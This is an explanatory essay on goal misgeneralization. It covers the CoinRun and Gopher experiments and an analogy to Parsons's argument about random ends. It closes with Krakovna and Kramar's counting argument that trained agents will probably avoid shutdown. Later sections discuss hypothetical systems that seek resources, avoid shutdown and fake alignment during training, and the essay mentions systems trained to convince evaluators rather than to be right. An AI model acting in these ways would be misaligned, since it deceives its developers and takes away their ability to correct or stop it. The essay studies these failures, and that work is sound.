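# Goal misgeneralization and whether learned goals are random relative to the training signal

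## How a trained agent can end up with an unintended goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) presented what they believed were the first demonstrations, using small video games. Within about a year, other researchers had an example from a language model. The failure can happen even when the designers score the system's behaviour correctly. The scores cover only the situations that come up in training, where several goals can earn the same score, and the system ends up with one of them. Researchers disagree about how arbitrary that outcome is and how well it could have been predicted.

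Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, the surroundings change, and from time to time the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numerical weights. The training algorithm changes the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. "Training signal" means the reward or, in other kinds of machine learning, the error measure (the loss) used in its place.

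The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, both in training and afterwards. The learned goal is what the trained agent competently pursues, including in situations unlike training. A proxy goal is a learned goal that agrees with the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. This matters because of distribution shift, which means that the situations a system meets in use differ from those it trained on. In an example from Koch and colleagues, a classifier that has seen cows only in Alpine pastures will typically fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because its training pictures never separated the animal from the grass. The classifier must still produce some answer for the beach picture, and that answer depends partly on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one of several solutions that fit its data equally well. Inductive bias can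 come from both the network's design and the training algorithm.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. Software generates a practically unlimited supply of levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

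Koch and colleagues trained agents on the unmodified game, using 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps. The agents learned to get past the obstacles and reach the coin reliably. The researchers then tested them on newly generated levels where the only change was that the coin lay at a random, reachable spot instead of at the end. The agents still got past the obstacles well but mostly ignored the coin. They sometimes ran into it by accident, but often they missed it and carried on to the right-hand end of the level, where there was nothing to collect.

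Such an agent still gets the coin quite often, but an untrained policy that heads right does almost as well. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* training at the same scale and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with relocated coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained policy that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the path of anything that heads right. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3.63 percentage points come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level that they illustrate, the agent jumps up and down against the right wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. The untrained baseline is the most useful number in either paper for judging what the trained agent was doing.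 However, Armstrong and colleagues wanted to show off a proprietary remedy, and their scoring differs from the original experiment's, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

"Reach the end of the level" only roughly describes that behaviour. The networks in these experiments have two outputs. The actor picks the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which the training algorithm uses to improve the actor. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, even though the critic's estimate peaked just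 in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to target the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, which is slightly oversimplified, since an agent with that goal would have stopped at the wall.

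The same pattern appears outside games. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of a small arithmetic task. Each example had an expression with two unknown variables, such as x + y − 3, and the model had to ask the user for their values before evaluating it. This is "few-shot" learning, in which the examples are in the prompt and the network's weights don't change. Gopher behaved correctly on new expressions with one or three unknowns. On expressions with no unknowns, it still always asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?". All ten examples had contained unknowns, so "evaluate the expression" and "ask something, then evaluate the expression" had required the same behaviour.

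Neither case shows how common the failure is, because researchers went looking for these examples and not every attempt worked. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that the arithmetic idea behind the Gopher example succeeded immediately, while a game with monsters and shields took a good deal of adjustment before it gave clean results. Other ideas never became good enough to publish. In one, the researchers thought a model that had learned to summarise news articles might invent real-world facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was just odd and didn't amount to competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The team says that a couple of its other examples needed no coaxing. In one of these, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited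 the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too and collected negative reward.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Koch and colleagues define the failure by way of reward. An agent trained on a reward function R suffers it if, in a new environment, the agent gets low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different objective". They call that other objective, R′, the agent's behavioural objective. Armstrong and colleagues put the same idea in symbols. Let E be the training environments and E′ the new ones, let π be the agent's policy, and write π^R for a policy that gets the most out of reward function R. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there is some R′ for which

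$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

In training, maximising R and maximising R′ lead to similar behaviour, and the agent's behaviour is consistent with both. In the new environments, they lead to different behaviour, and the agent acts as if it maximises R′. In CoinRun, R rewards touching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand side of the level.

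*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reported the Gopher result, defines goal misgeneralization more broadly, as a failure of robustness in which "the learned program competently pursues an undesired goal". This definition covers any learning algorithm, with or without a reward, and doesn't require a clean break between training and use. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that every moment at which a system acts can be treated as a test, with all its earlier experience as the training. In one example, an agent in a small simulated world never stops learning and is rewarded for chopping trees. It learned to chop as fast as it could and wiped out the trees, though chopping sustainably would have earned more reward. The wording of the definition has hardly changed since, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent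 that performs competently but pursues unintended goals on inputs unlike its training.

Both definitions depend on competence, which needs a clear test because even random twitching maximises some reward function. Koch and colleagues therefore borrow a test that compares two ways of predicting a system's path through a grid. One treats the system as an agent that heads for some square, with occasional random steps. The other treats it as a device, a fixed table that maps whatever lies directly ahead to the next move. The test averages the probability of the observed path over all possible target squares, does the same over all possible tables, and compares the two averages. When the goal had moved but a path still ran efficiently to its old location, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced the path. A path that imitated a policy with one memorised route, wandering at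 random until it reached that route, got 0.0674. In these examples, then, the test could distinguish a wrong goal from a lost ability. However, the researchers constructed the paths to fit the categories, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, researchers still have to judge by watching what the agent does.

A wrong goal and a lost ability can both lead to low reward, but they differ in how much harm they can do and how they can be fixed. Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents and not much else, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly by the standard of the right one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions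 and one that rates those results. Improving the predictions would normally make failures rarer. But if the ratings are systematically off, better predictions could make things worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong thing.

The other neighbouring failure is reward misspecification, in which the designers reward something other than what they want and the system learns to produce it. When a system exploits such a reward, this is called specification gaming. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. Applying the training reward to the unwanted behaviour distinguishes this failure from goal misgeneralization. Convincing the evaluators scores well, while the CoinRun agent at the end wall scores nothing, even under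 the reward it was trained on.

The test can be hard to run. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI, was trained on human ratings meant to make it helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would advise users on how to rob a grocery store. This may not be goal misgeneralization, because the raters had been told to put helpfulness first. When asked, the model's developers guessed that some raters would have scored such answers high and others low. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* concludes that the label depends on whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and predicts that such questions will get harder as systems grow more complicated.

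### When it happens

Koch and colleagues name three conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust abilities, since otherwise it tends to memorise short sequences of moves that fail when anything changes. Second, some proxy must approximately track the true reward in training. Third, the proxy and the true reward must diverge in the new environment. They regard the first two as very weak requirements, because almost every real problem calls for diverse training and complex environments contain many proxies.

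The word "approximately" in the second condition matters because a proxy need not match the reward perfectly. The proxy in CoinRun did, but the one in another game from the same paper did not. In that game, the agent wanders a maze with keys and chests and earns reward only by opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Occasionally it got stuck trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory in the corner of the screen. Picking up a key had never earned reward by itself, but it was a step toward reward and happened more often than the reward did.

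All three conditions can hold without the failure occurring. An agent could train on the same CoinRun levels, with the same proxy available, and still learn to seek coins, so that it would pursue them when they were moved. The conditions only make the failure possible. Koch and colleagues say that whether it occurs "depends mostly on" the model's inductive biases. In the later version, they add that when the training data leave the reward ambiguous, the failure is unavoidable if those biases do not match the intended behaviour.

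"Failure" may be the wrong word for this behavior. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, but "go right" was a correct lesson on all 100,000 training levels. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin when nothing distinguished the coin from the end of the level, but they reply that this ambiguity is exactly the difficulty. The behavior is a mistake only relative to what the designers intended, which was not in the training data.

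### What "goal" means here

So far "goal" has described behaviour. Koch and colleagues define the word using the intentional stance, a concept from the philosophy of mind. By this definition, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. They do not assume that the network contains anything that represents the goal.

Ngo and colleagues use a stronger notion of a goal. They say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models for estimating the current situation, predicting what an action will change, and predicting reward. At each step PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted reward. If its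 reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those representations are its goals, and the reward model is the part of the system that holds them.

The CoinRun agents have no such separate parts. They are "model-free", meaning that a single network maps the image on the screen to an action. Such a network could still do something similar implicitly, and Ngo and colleagues left open how much existing networks do this. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes, simple readouts applied to a network's internal state, to decode plans from a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The decoded plans tended to form connected paths and developed step by step. Plans decoded from an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man looked similar, but the probe scores were relatively low, perhaps because the probes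 captured only a correlate of the concepts the agent used to plan. This is decent evidence that planning can arise without anyone building it in. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a decoded route shows where the agent is heading but not which feature of the destination matters.

A network that moves right and dodges whatever is in front of it would produce all of the CoinRun results without any planning. When the wall was permeable, the actor ran straight past the state to which the critic assigned the highest value, which seems, if anything, to favour this simpler explanation.

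The behavioural sense of "goal" is enough for the CoinRun and Gopher results and for both definitions, but the more alarming claims in this area need the stronger sense, in which a system predicts outcomes and chooses by them. Ngo and colleagues argue that future systems with unintended goals would acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. They also argue that such a system might behave well in training so that its developers deploy it and the training algorithm leaves its goals alone, which they call deceptive alignment. Shah and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical system, which behaves in training exactly as an intended one would because it knows it will be penalised for acting against its designers' intentions. A mere tendency to move right doesn't support any of these claims. In their 2022 paper, since revised, Ngo and colleagues claim that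 planning of this kind will become much more extensive over time, not that today's networks already qualify. The games show that an agent can keep its abilities while pursuing an unintended goal, but the claims about seeking resources, avoiding shutdown and deceiving developers need other evidence.

The behavioural sense has its own weakness, because a finite record of behaviour fits more than one goal. In CoinRun, moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" but left both "reach the end" and "move right" possible, and separating those two required a permeable wall. Some further change to the game might well show that "move right" also covers more than one goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions: full observability,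 optimal pursuit of the goal, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an experimenter who can design any environment. It considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

The behavioural sense of "goal" is enough, though, for asking whether learned goals are arbitrary, because the puzzle already appears in what the agents did. In the original game, the coin was always at the end of the level, so training on more levels of the same kind could not have separated the two goals. Koch and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure rarer, but the agents in the main experiment never saw such a level. Those agents still headed right, towards the end of the level, with some consistency, and the reward does not explain why they did so rather than pursue the coin. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*,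 a forum post, raises the possibility that some implicit Occam's razor selects simple goals, which is one of several candidate explanations.

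## What Parsons meant by random ends, and how the idea applies to training

When two goals earn the same reward on every training level, the reward can't explain why an agent learned one rather than the other. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons found a similar gap in theories of human behaviour. In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), he examined theories that explain how people choose means to their ends but not where the ends come from. He argued that such theories must either treat ends as random or say that biology and surroundings determine them, which leaves people no choice, and he found both options unacceptable. Applying his argument to training is only an analogy, and parts of it fit badly, but it shows how many different claims the word "random" can cover.

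### The parts of an act

Parsons started from the "unit act", the smallest piece of behaviour that still counts as action. In the passage that defines it, reprinted as *The Unit Act of Action Systems*, an act has an actor and an end, which is a future state of affairs the actor works toward. It takes place in a situation made up of conditions, which the actor can't change, and means, which the actor can. It also has a "normative orientation", a standard for choosing among the available means. *Overcoming Structure and Agency*, a paper that compares Parsons with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, mentions his example of a student handing in a paper. The student is the actor, and passing the course might be the end. The deadline would be a condition, the library a means, and a rule against copying part of the normative orientation.

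For theoretical purposes, Parsons defined an end more strictly, as the difference between the future state the actor anticipates and the state that would have come about if the actor had not intervened (quoted in Proctor, 1977, *Science and action in the work of Talcott Parsons 1928-50*). Someone who sits and waits for the sunset does not, in this sense, have the sunset as an end. Parsons also counted the actor's own body as part of the situation, so a bad leg is a condition of climbing a hill, just as the slope is.

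Parsons held that an actor's choice of means is neither random nor determined by conditions alone, so the standard for choosing them must be an "independent, determinate selective factor". He wanted such a factor for ends too, and thought that one influential kind of theory couldn't provide it.

He called that theory utilitarian and gave it four features: atomism, rationality, empiricism and randomness of ends. Atomism means explaining acts or individuals one at a time. Rationality is choosing the means that would work best by scientific standards, given the actor's situation and knowledge. Empiricism, as Parsons used the word, includes mistaking a theory's concepts for a full description of the facts. Randomness of ends means that each end comes from a source the theory can't explain, such as the "passions" in Thomas Hobbes's philosophy. Such a theory can explain why a shopper who wants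 apples goes to the cheaper stall, but not why the shopper wants apples.

### The dilemma

Parsons's argument against this theory, the utilitarian dilemma, takes up only a few pages of the book. With the passages that Proctor quotes, it can be laid out in five steps:

1. An actor's choice of ends either is an independent factor in action or is not.
2. Suppose it is. In this theory, the only meaningful relation between an actor and the world is scientific knowledge of causes and effects. That knowledge can show which means lead to an end, but it can't select the end. Nothing else in the theory selects it either, so ends are random.
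3. Suppose instead that ends are not random. Then the actor must have grounds for choosing them, and the only grounds the theory allows are scientific knowledge of some facts.
4. An end lies in the future, and scientific knowledge of the future can only be a prediction from the present and the past.
5. The actor's "end" is therefore a forecast of where the situation is heading, and acting becomes a matter of adapting to it. The conditions determine the act. For most practical purposes, Parsons says, these conditions are heredity and environment.

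The fourth step does the most to undermine the idea of an end. If an end is the difference between what the actor aims at and what would have happened anyway, an actor who can aim only at what they predict will happen has no end.

Parsons extended the argument to mistakes. People often choose poor means, and the theory can attribute this only to ignorance or error, which it can again explain only by heredity and environment. He concluded that a positivist (here, someone who recognises only scientific knowledge of the world) who gives up either random ends or perfect rationality ends up explaining action by biology.

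Proctor objects to the fifth step, which he calls a "perplexing jump". Someone who thinks that people base their ends on knowledge of their situation could explain their actions by that knowledge rather than by the situation itself. Two people in the same burning building will act differently if only one of them knows about the back stairs. Proctor reads Parsons as treating the actor's knowledge as a mere reflection of the conditions. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Parsons could reply that heredity and environment also determine what each person knows, but wherever the knowledge came from, it would be just as useful for explaining who takes the stairs.

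Parsons's larger purpose was to explain how social order is possible. He regarded Hobbes's system as almost a pure case of utilitarianism. Hobbes began with independent people pursuing their own ends, and according to *Overcoming Structure and Agency* he could explain order only by adding an absolute sovereign, who removed that independence. The paper then argues that truly independent individuals would choose different ends, which would make predictable and repeatable action impossible. It likens this to Saul Kripke's argument that someone's past use of a rule never settles how to apply it next. This conclusion is stronger than the dilemma supports. Independence means that one person's ends don't depend on another's. It doesn't determine how often those ends coincide, and people who have never met can all want food and sleep.

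### When a gap in a theory amounts to randomness

The second step is to infer that people's ends are random from the fact that nothing in the theory selects them. This inference works only if the theory is complete, meaning that nothing it leaves out affects what people do.

In a passage that Proctor quotes, Parsons attributes to the positivists he describes the view that science is man's "sole possible significant cognitive relation" to the world outside him. On that view, if science doesn't supply an end, nothing else could make sense of it. An economist who takes people's tastes as given and leaves their origin to psychologists claims only that economics doesn't explain those tastes.

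Parsons's first chapter helps draw this distinction. He calls a theory "logically closed" when each implication of its propositions appears as another proposition in the same theory, and he compares this to a set of simultaneous equations with as many independent equations as variables. He warns against confusing logical closure with "empirical" closure, and he connects that confusion with empiricism, one of the four features of the utilitarian system. To extend his comparison, the equation x + y = 10 does not determine x, which is a reason to look for a second equation rather than to conclude that x is random.

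Parsons also used the term "residual category" for the facts a theory leaves over. People know about these facts, and may even describe them quite well, but the theory defines them only by their failure to fit its own concepts. He compared a theory to a searchlight that makes one spot bright and leaves everything around it dark. One of his examples is the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of society as a reality of its own kind, which began as a residual category. Ends seem to have the same status in the utilitarian theory, which can define them only as whatever its account of means and conditions doesn't explain.

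Parsons wrote that one kind of scientific progress consists of forming positive concepts from these residual categories and checking those concepts against the facts. Any single theory will always have some residual categories, but other theories can define the same facts positively. He thought the ablest defenders of a theory tend to state its residual categories openly, while dogmatists deny that they exist or matter. He considered growing interest in them the surest sign that the theory is about to change. So even by Parsons's account, a theory that can't explain ends may just need to be supplemented by another theory.

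Scholars dispute whether anyone held the theory Parsons attacked. Camic (1979), in *The utilitarians revisited*, charged that Parsons had misdescribed the utilitarians. As *Overcoming Structure and Agency* summarises the charge, Parsons's account does not fit the work of Jeremy Bentham or John Stuart Mill, and he in effect invented a mythology to justify a theory he already wanted to promote. The paper replies that Parsons was really attacking individualism, above all the rational actor of economics, and points out that his section on "the utilitarian system" doesn't discuss Bentham or Mill. Parsons's introduction supports this reply, because it says that he uses "utilitarian" in a technical sense and chose the label only for convenience.

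The reply restores the logic of the dilemma, but it doesn't show that any real thinker's theory had all four features at once. Empiricism is the most important one to check, because the step from unexplained ends to random ends depends on it. *Durkheim and The Structure of Social Action* (1979) matches the four features to four stages in Durkheim's thought, and finds that the most questionable part of Parsons's account is its portrayal of Durkheim as stubbornly committed to empiricism.

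### Applying the dilemma to training

The counterpart of the utilitarian theory is the explanation that an agent pursues whatever earned it reward. In CoinRun, this explanation correctly rules out some goals, such as standing still, which earned nothing, but it doesn't distinguish seeking the coin from heading right.

Treating this explanation as complete means calling the agent's preference for heading right random. Anyone who denies that it is random has to look for other causes. The network's architecture and starting weights would correspond to heredity, and the training levels and their order would correspond to environment.

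Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome mostly to inductive biases, so they do not treat the reward as a complete explanation. In Parsons's terms, they are able theorists who openly state what the reward leaves unexplained. Whether "inductive bias" is a positive concept or just a name for what is unexplained is a separate question. The dilemma therefore has the same weakness here that Camic saw in the original, because it refutes only people who think the reward alone settles the goal.

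The largest difference between the two cases is that Parsons wanted to protect free will. He called his alternative "voluntaristic", and Proctor traces it to a faith in people's power to control their own destiny, whatever their heredity and environment. Parsons therefore saw reducing ends to those causes as a defeat. With a CoinRun agent, there is no free will to defend. Its goal plainly has causes, and finding them would be a success, so the choice between random and caused goals is no longer a dilemma but a factual question about how regularly the same causes produce the same goal.

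Finding the causes would not necessarily eliminate randomness, though. Chance helps set a network's starting weights and the order of its data, so the network's counterpart to heredity already contains chance. Two training runs could end with different goals even if heredity and environment fully explained each one. The same is true of people, since chance helps decide which genes a child gets from each parent.

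The analogy is also untidy because the reward appears on both sides of it. The explanation with the gap is about reward, but the reward is also part of the network's training environment, so it would make little sense to ask whether the reward or the environment determined the goal. It is better to compare what the reward determines alone with what it determines together with the architecture, the starting weights and the rest of the data.

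Training also has no equivalent of the problem of social order. Parsons needed to explain how the ends of many people who live together become compatible. Agents from separate training runs usually never meet, so there is no conflict between them if one seeks coins and another heads right.

Parsons's own solution was that members of a society have common values. They share certain ultimate ends, which bring some order to their separate acts without the conditions dictating what each person does. According to the course notes for the University of Regina's *Sociology 319*, people have strong natural drives, but society directs these drives, and people select particular ends and work toward them. On this view, ends are neither random nor simply the product of biology.

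Shared architecture and shared data might help make separate agents' goals agree, as common values do, without being values in Parsons's sense. Separate runs usually share an architecture, which could make their goals more alike. A language model also trains on text by people who largely agree that, say, theft is wrong, so the text could connect goals in ways that no reward function specifies. But Parsons would have classed the architecture as heredity and the text as environment. He distinguished values from such conditions by the effort values require. Conditions act on people automatically, whereas norms, as Proctor explains, have no effect until someone holds them as ideals and struggles to carry them out against resistance. A training algorithm adjusts weights automatically, whether or not anything in the network strives for anything. A system that held a standard and corrected its own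 behaviour by it would come closer to having values in Parsons's sense, but nothing in the CoinRun results suggests that those agents did this.

One of Parsons's remarks about norms does apply to training. He wrote that people falling short of a norm does not prove the norm is unimportant, only that it is "not alone important". Similarly, the reward for reaching the coin shaped most of what the agent can do without determining its goal. An agent that runs past the coin still avoids the monsters and lava, which it learned to do because reaching the coin was rewarded.

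### Four meanings of "random"

The claim that learned goals are random relative to the training signal can mean at least four things: that the signal does not explain the goal, that the goal is unrelated to what the designers intended, that the goal varies between training runs, or that nobody could have predicted it. Parsons mostly meant something like the first, because his complaint was that the theory could not make ends intelligible. *Overcoming Structure and Agency* shifts from that meaning to ends that differ between individuals and that nobody can predict. The four claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the other three are false, as the invented examples below show.

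A goal can be the one researchers intended, appear in every training run, and be predicted in advance, even though the training signal does not explain it. This would be the case if every agent trained on the original CoinRun levels went for the coin, wherever the researchers later moved it, and the researchers had expected this because the same kind of network had sought coins in other games. The reward would still not explain the goal, because heading right would have earned just as much in training.

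Suppose that a programmer's mistake in a game about collecting coins rewards the agent for bumping into trees, and that the levels are varied enough that no other goal earns as much reward. Every training run produces an agent that seeks trees because of this reward, and anyone who had read the code could have predicted it. But the goal has nothing to do with what the designers wanted.

An example of goals that vary between runs has to be more contrived, because the reward is normally the same for every seed. Suppose that the designers want an agent that fetches a ball and don't mind whether the ball is red or blue. They let the random seed, the number that sets a run's chance elements, determine which colour earns the reward. Some runs produce agents that fetch red balls and others produce agents that fetch blue ones. In each run, the reward explains the goal, the designers are satisfied,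 and anyone who checks the seed knows the colour beforehand. In the usual case, where the reward is the same but the goals still differ between runs, the reward can't have determined the goal and so doesn't explain it.

A goal can also be unpredictable without being random in any of the other ways. For example, a reward might always sit on the same one of a hundred squares, picked by a very long calculation that nobody has done before training starts. The designers want the agent to reach whichever square it turns out to be. In every run, the agent learns to go to that square, and the reward fully explains why, but nobody could have named the square in advance.

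The actual CoinRun result is random in some of these ways but not in others. The reward did not explain why the agents headed right, but heading right was closely related to what the designers wanted, because it led to the coin in training. Proxy goals in general differ from the intended goal but are related to it. The claim that learned goals are random, in the sense of having nothing to do with the intended goal, is therefore much stronger than goal misgeneralization requires. Only retraining can show whether a goal varies between runs, and whether anyone could have predicted the goal depends on what they knew beforehand.

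Someone may be able to predict how often each goal will appear across training runs without being able to predict the goal of any one run. Durkheim's suicide statistics have the same limit. Parsons mentions Durkheim's finding that the suicide rate in the French army was, for a certain period, considerably higher than among civilians. Such a rate can hold steady for years without allowing anyone to predict which soldiers will die by suicide.

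The same distinction can be written down for training. Let s be the random seed and let C be everything else about a training run, including the architecture, the algorithm, the reward and the levels. If the software is exactly repeatable, the learned goal g is a function of the two:

$$g = f(C, s)$$

C and the seed s together determine the learned goal g. If C stays fixed and the seed varies, the goals follow a distribution P(g | C), which gives the share of seeds that lead to each goal.

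Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of seeds lead to an agent that seeks the coin and 30% to one that heads right. In 100 runs with independently chosen seeds, the expected number of coin-seekers is 70, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 4.6$$

A forecaster who knew the 70% figure could usually predict, to within about nine, how many of a hundred runs would end with the coin as the goal. For a single run, the best guess would always be "coin", and it would be wrong 30% of the time. Two runs would end with the same goal only 58% of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If 99% of seeds led to the coin, two runs would agree about 98% of the time, and the forecast for a single run would be nearly as reliable as the forecast for a hundred.

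However, even if all 100 runs ended with the same goal, someone who had seen none of them might not be able to predict which goal it was. Counting the goals after the runs isn't prediction either, because the count applies only to that C. Prediction means getting the share of runs that end with each goal right in advance, for an architecture or a set of levels that nobody has tried.

A forecast of the shares is more useful when there are more runs. A researcher who trains hundreds of small agents can check the forecast directly and use it. But in the 70/30 example, a developer who can afford only one large run would still face a 30% chance of getting an agent that heads right.

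## The case that learned goals are arbitrary

Training covers a finite number of situations, and the case that learned goals are arbitrary begins with how little a finite record settles. The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known illustration in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic asks how they know that by "plus" they have always meant addition and not another function, "quus", which works like this:

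$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition, but quus gives 5 for the new sum. The sceptic can reinterpret any method the person says they were following in the same way. If they say they were counting two heaps of marbles together, they have only ever counted a finite number of heaps, so their past counting doesn't settle what they meant by "count".

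Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which function the person meant. A trained network is different, because its weights fix what it will do with any input, including inputs no one has tried. The sceptic's point about evidence still applies, since no one can tell from the training record alone how the network will behave on new inputs. But the sceptic never claims that anyone is likely to answer 5.

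Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues along similar lines that nobody can reliably align AI systems with human values. He makes this case in an academic paper, *'Interpretability' and 'alignment' are fool's errands*, and summarised it in a 2025 Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Everything the model did before that date fits both functions. Researchers can test only a tiny part of the practically infinite number of situations in which people can put a language model. Arvan thinks studying the network's inner workings has the same limit. He concludes that society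 can keep AI systems in line only as it does people, through policing, military force and social incentives.

That date passed without an AI takeover, but this doesn't refute the argument, because anyone can rewrite the function with a later date. The argument is weak because it applies equally to any prediction from past evidence. A bridge that has stood for fifty years fits both "it holds" and "it holds until next Tuesday", yet people drive over it because they think the first is more likely. The argument also undermines Arvan's own remedy. Deterrence works only if someone can predict how a system will respond to threats it hasn't faced before, and by his argument no amount of evidence could make that prediction reliable. He gives good reason to think that testing can't prove a model safe, but not that a model which passes its tests probably has the wrong goal.

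### Counting the goals that fit

To claim that a learned goal is probably wrong, one needs probabilities, and the easiest way to get them is to count. Suppose that training covers everything an agent will ever meet except ten situations, each of which offers two options. For the purpose of counting, treat a goal as a list of the option it favours in each situation. The training record fills in the whole list apart from the last ten entries, so the number of goals that fit is

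$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

Only one of the 1,024 goals matches the intended goal everywhere. If all are equally likely, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of learning it. With thirty untrained situations instead of ten, the chance falls below one in a billion.

Equal weighting also means that the agent has a 50% chance of choosing either option in any untrained situation, however it behaved in training, because exactly half of the 1,024 goals favour each one. On average it would do the intended thing in five of the ten situations, and it would do so in at least nine only about 1% of the time (11 of the 1,024 goals). Training on one of the ten would cut the number of possible goals to 512 but leave the odds in the other nine unchanged.

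An agent that in effect chose at random in every new situation would lose its abilities along with its goal. The CoinRun agents kept their skills on new levels and kept heading in the same direction. So anyone who thinks that learned goals are arbitrary has to spread the probability over something other than lists of choices.

### Drawing a goal at random

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead assume that the agent plans competently and spread probability over the things it might value. Earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues had shown that most reward functions give an agent reason to seek power, roughly in the sense of keeping its options open. But training doesn't pick from all possible reward functions, so Krakovna and Kramar consider only those that fit the agent's training.

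For simplicity, they treat a goal as a reward function θ that gives every state of the environment a value. Let π(s) be the action that the trained agent takes in state s, and let Q_θ(s, a) be the reward that θ leads one to expect from taking action a there. The training-compatible goal set is then

$$G_T = \{\theta : Q_\theta(s, \pi(s)) \geq Q_\theta(s, a) \text{ for every action } a \text{ and every } s \in S_{\text{train}}\}$$

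where S_train contains the states that the agent visited in training. In words, a goal is in the set if everything the agent does in those states is the best thing to do by that goal. For CoinRun, the paper says that the set includes two types of goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. It then assumes that training draws the learned goal from the set uniformly at random.

Suppose the agent finds itself in a state that never came up in training. It can shut down, which leads to a final state whose reward it receives once, or it can go to any of n other new states, which it can revisit any number of times. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative and that future rewards count for nearly as much as present ones.

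Take any goal in the set by which shutting down is best. It must value the final state more than any of the n revisitable states, since those can pay again and again. Swap the value of the final state with the value of one of the n. This gives another goal, which fits the training equally well because neither state occurred in it, but by which the agent should stay on and keep collecting the higher reward. There are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it, and with a uniform draw

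$$P(\text{agent avoids shutdown}) \geq \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine revisitable states, the probability is at least 90%, and with 99 it is at least 99%.

A small example shows why shutdown does so badly. Suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and the agent can reach one of the n states in one step and stay there. Staying is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 times the reward for one visit. Shutdown can be the best choice only if the final state's reward is at least ten times that state's reward.

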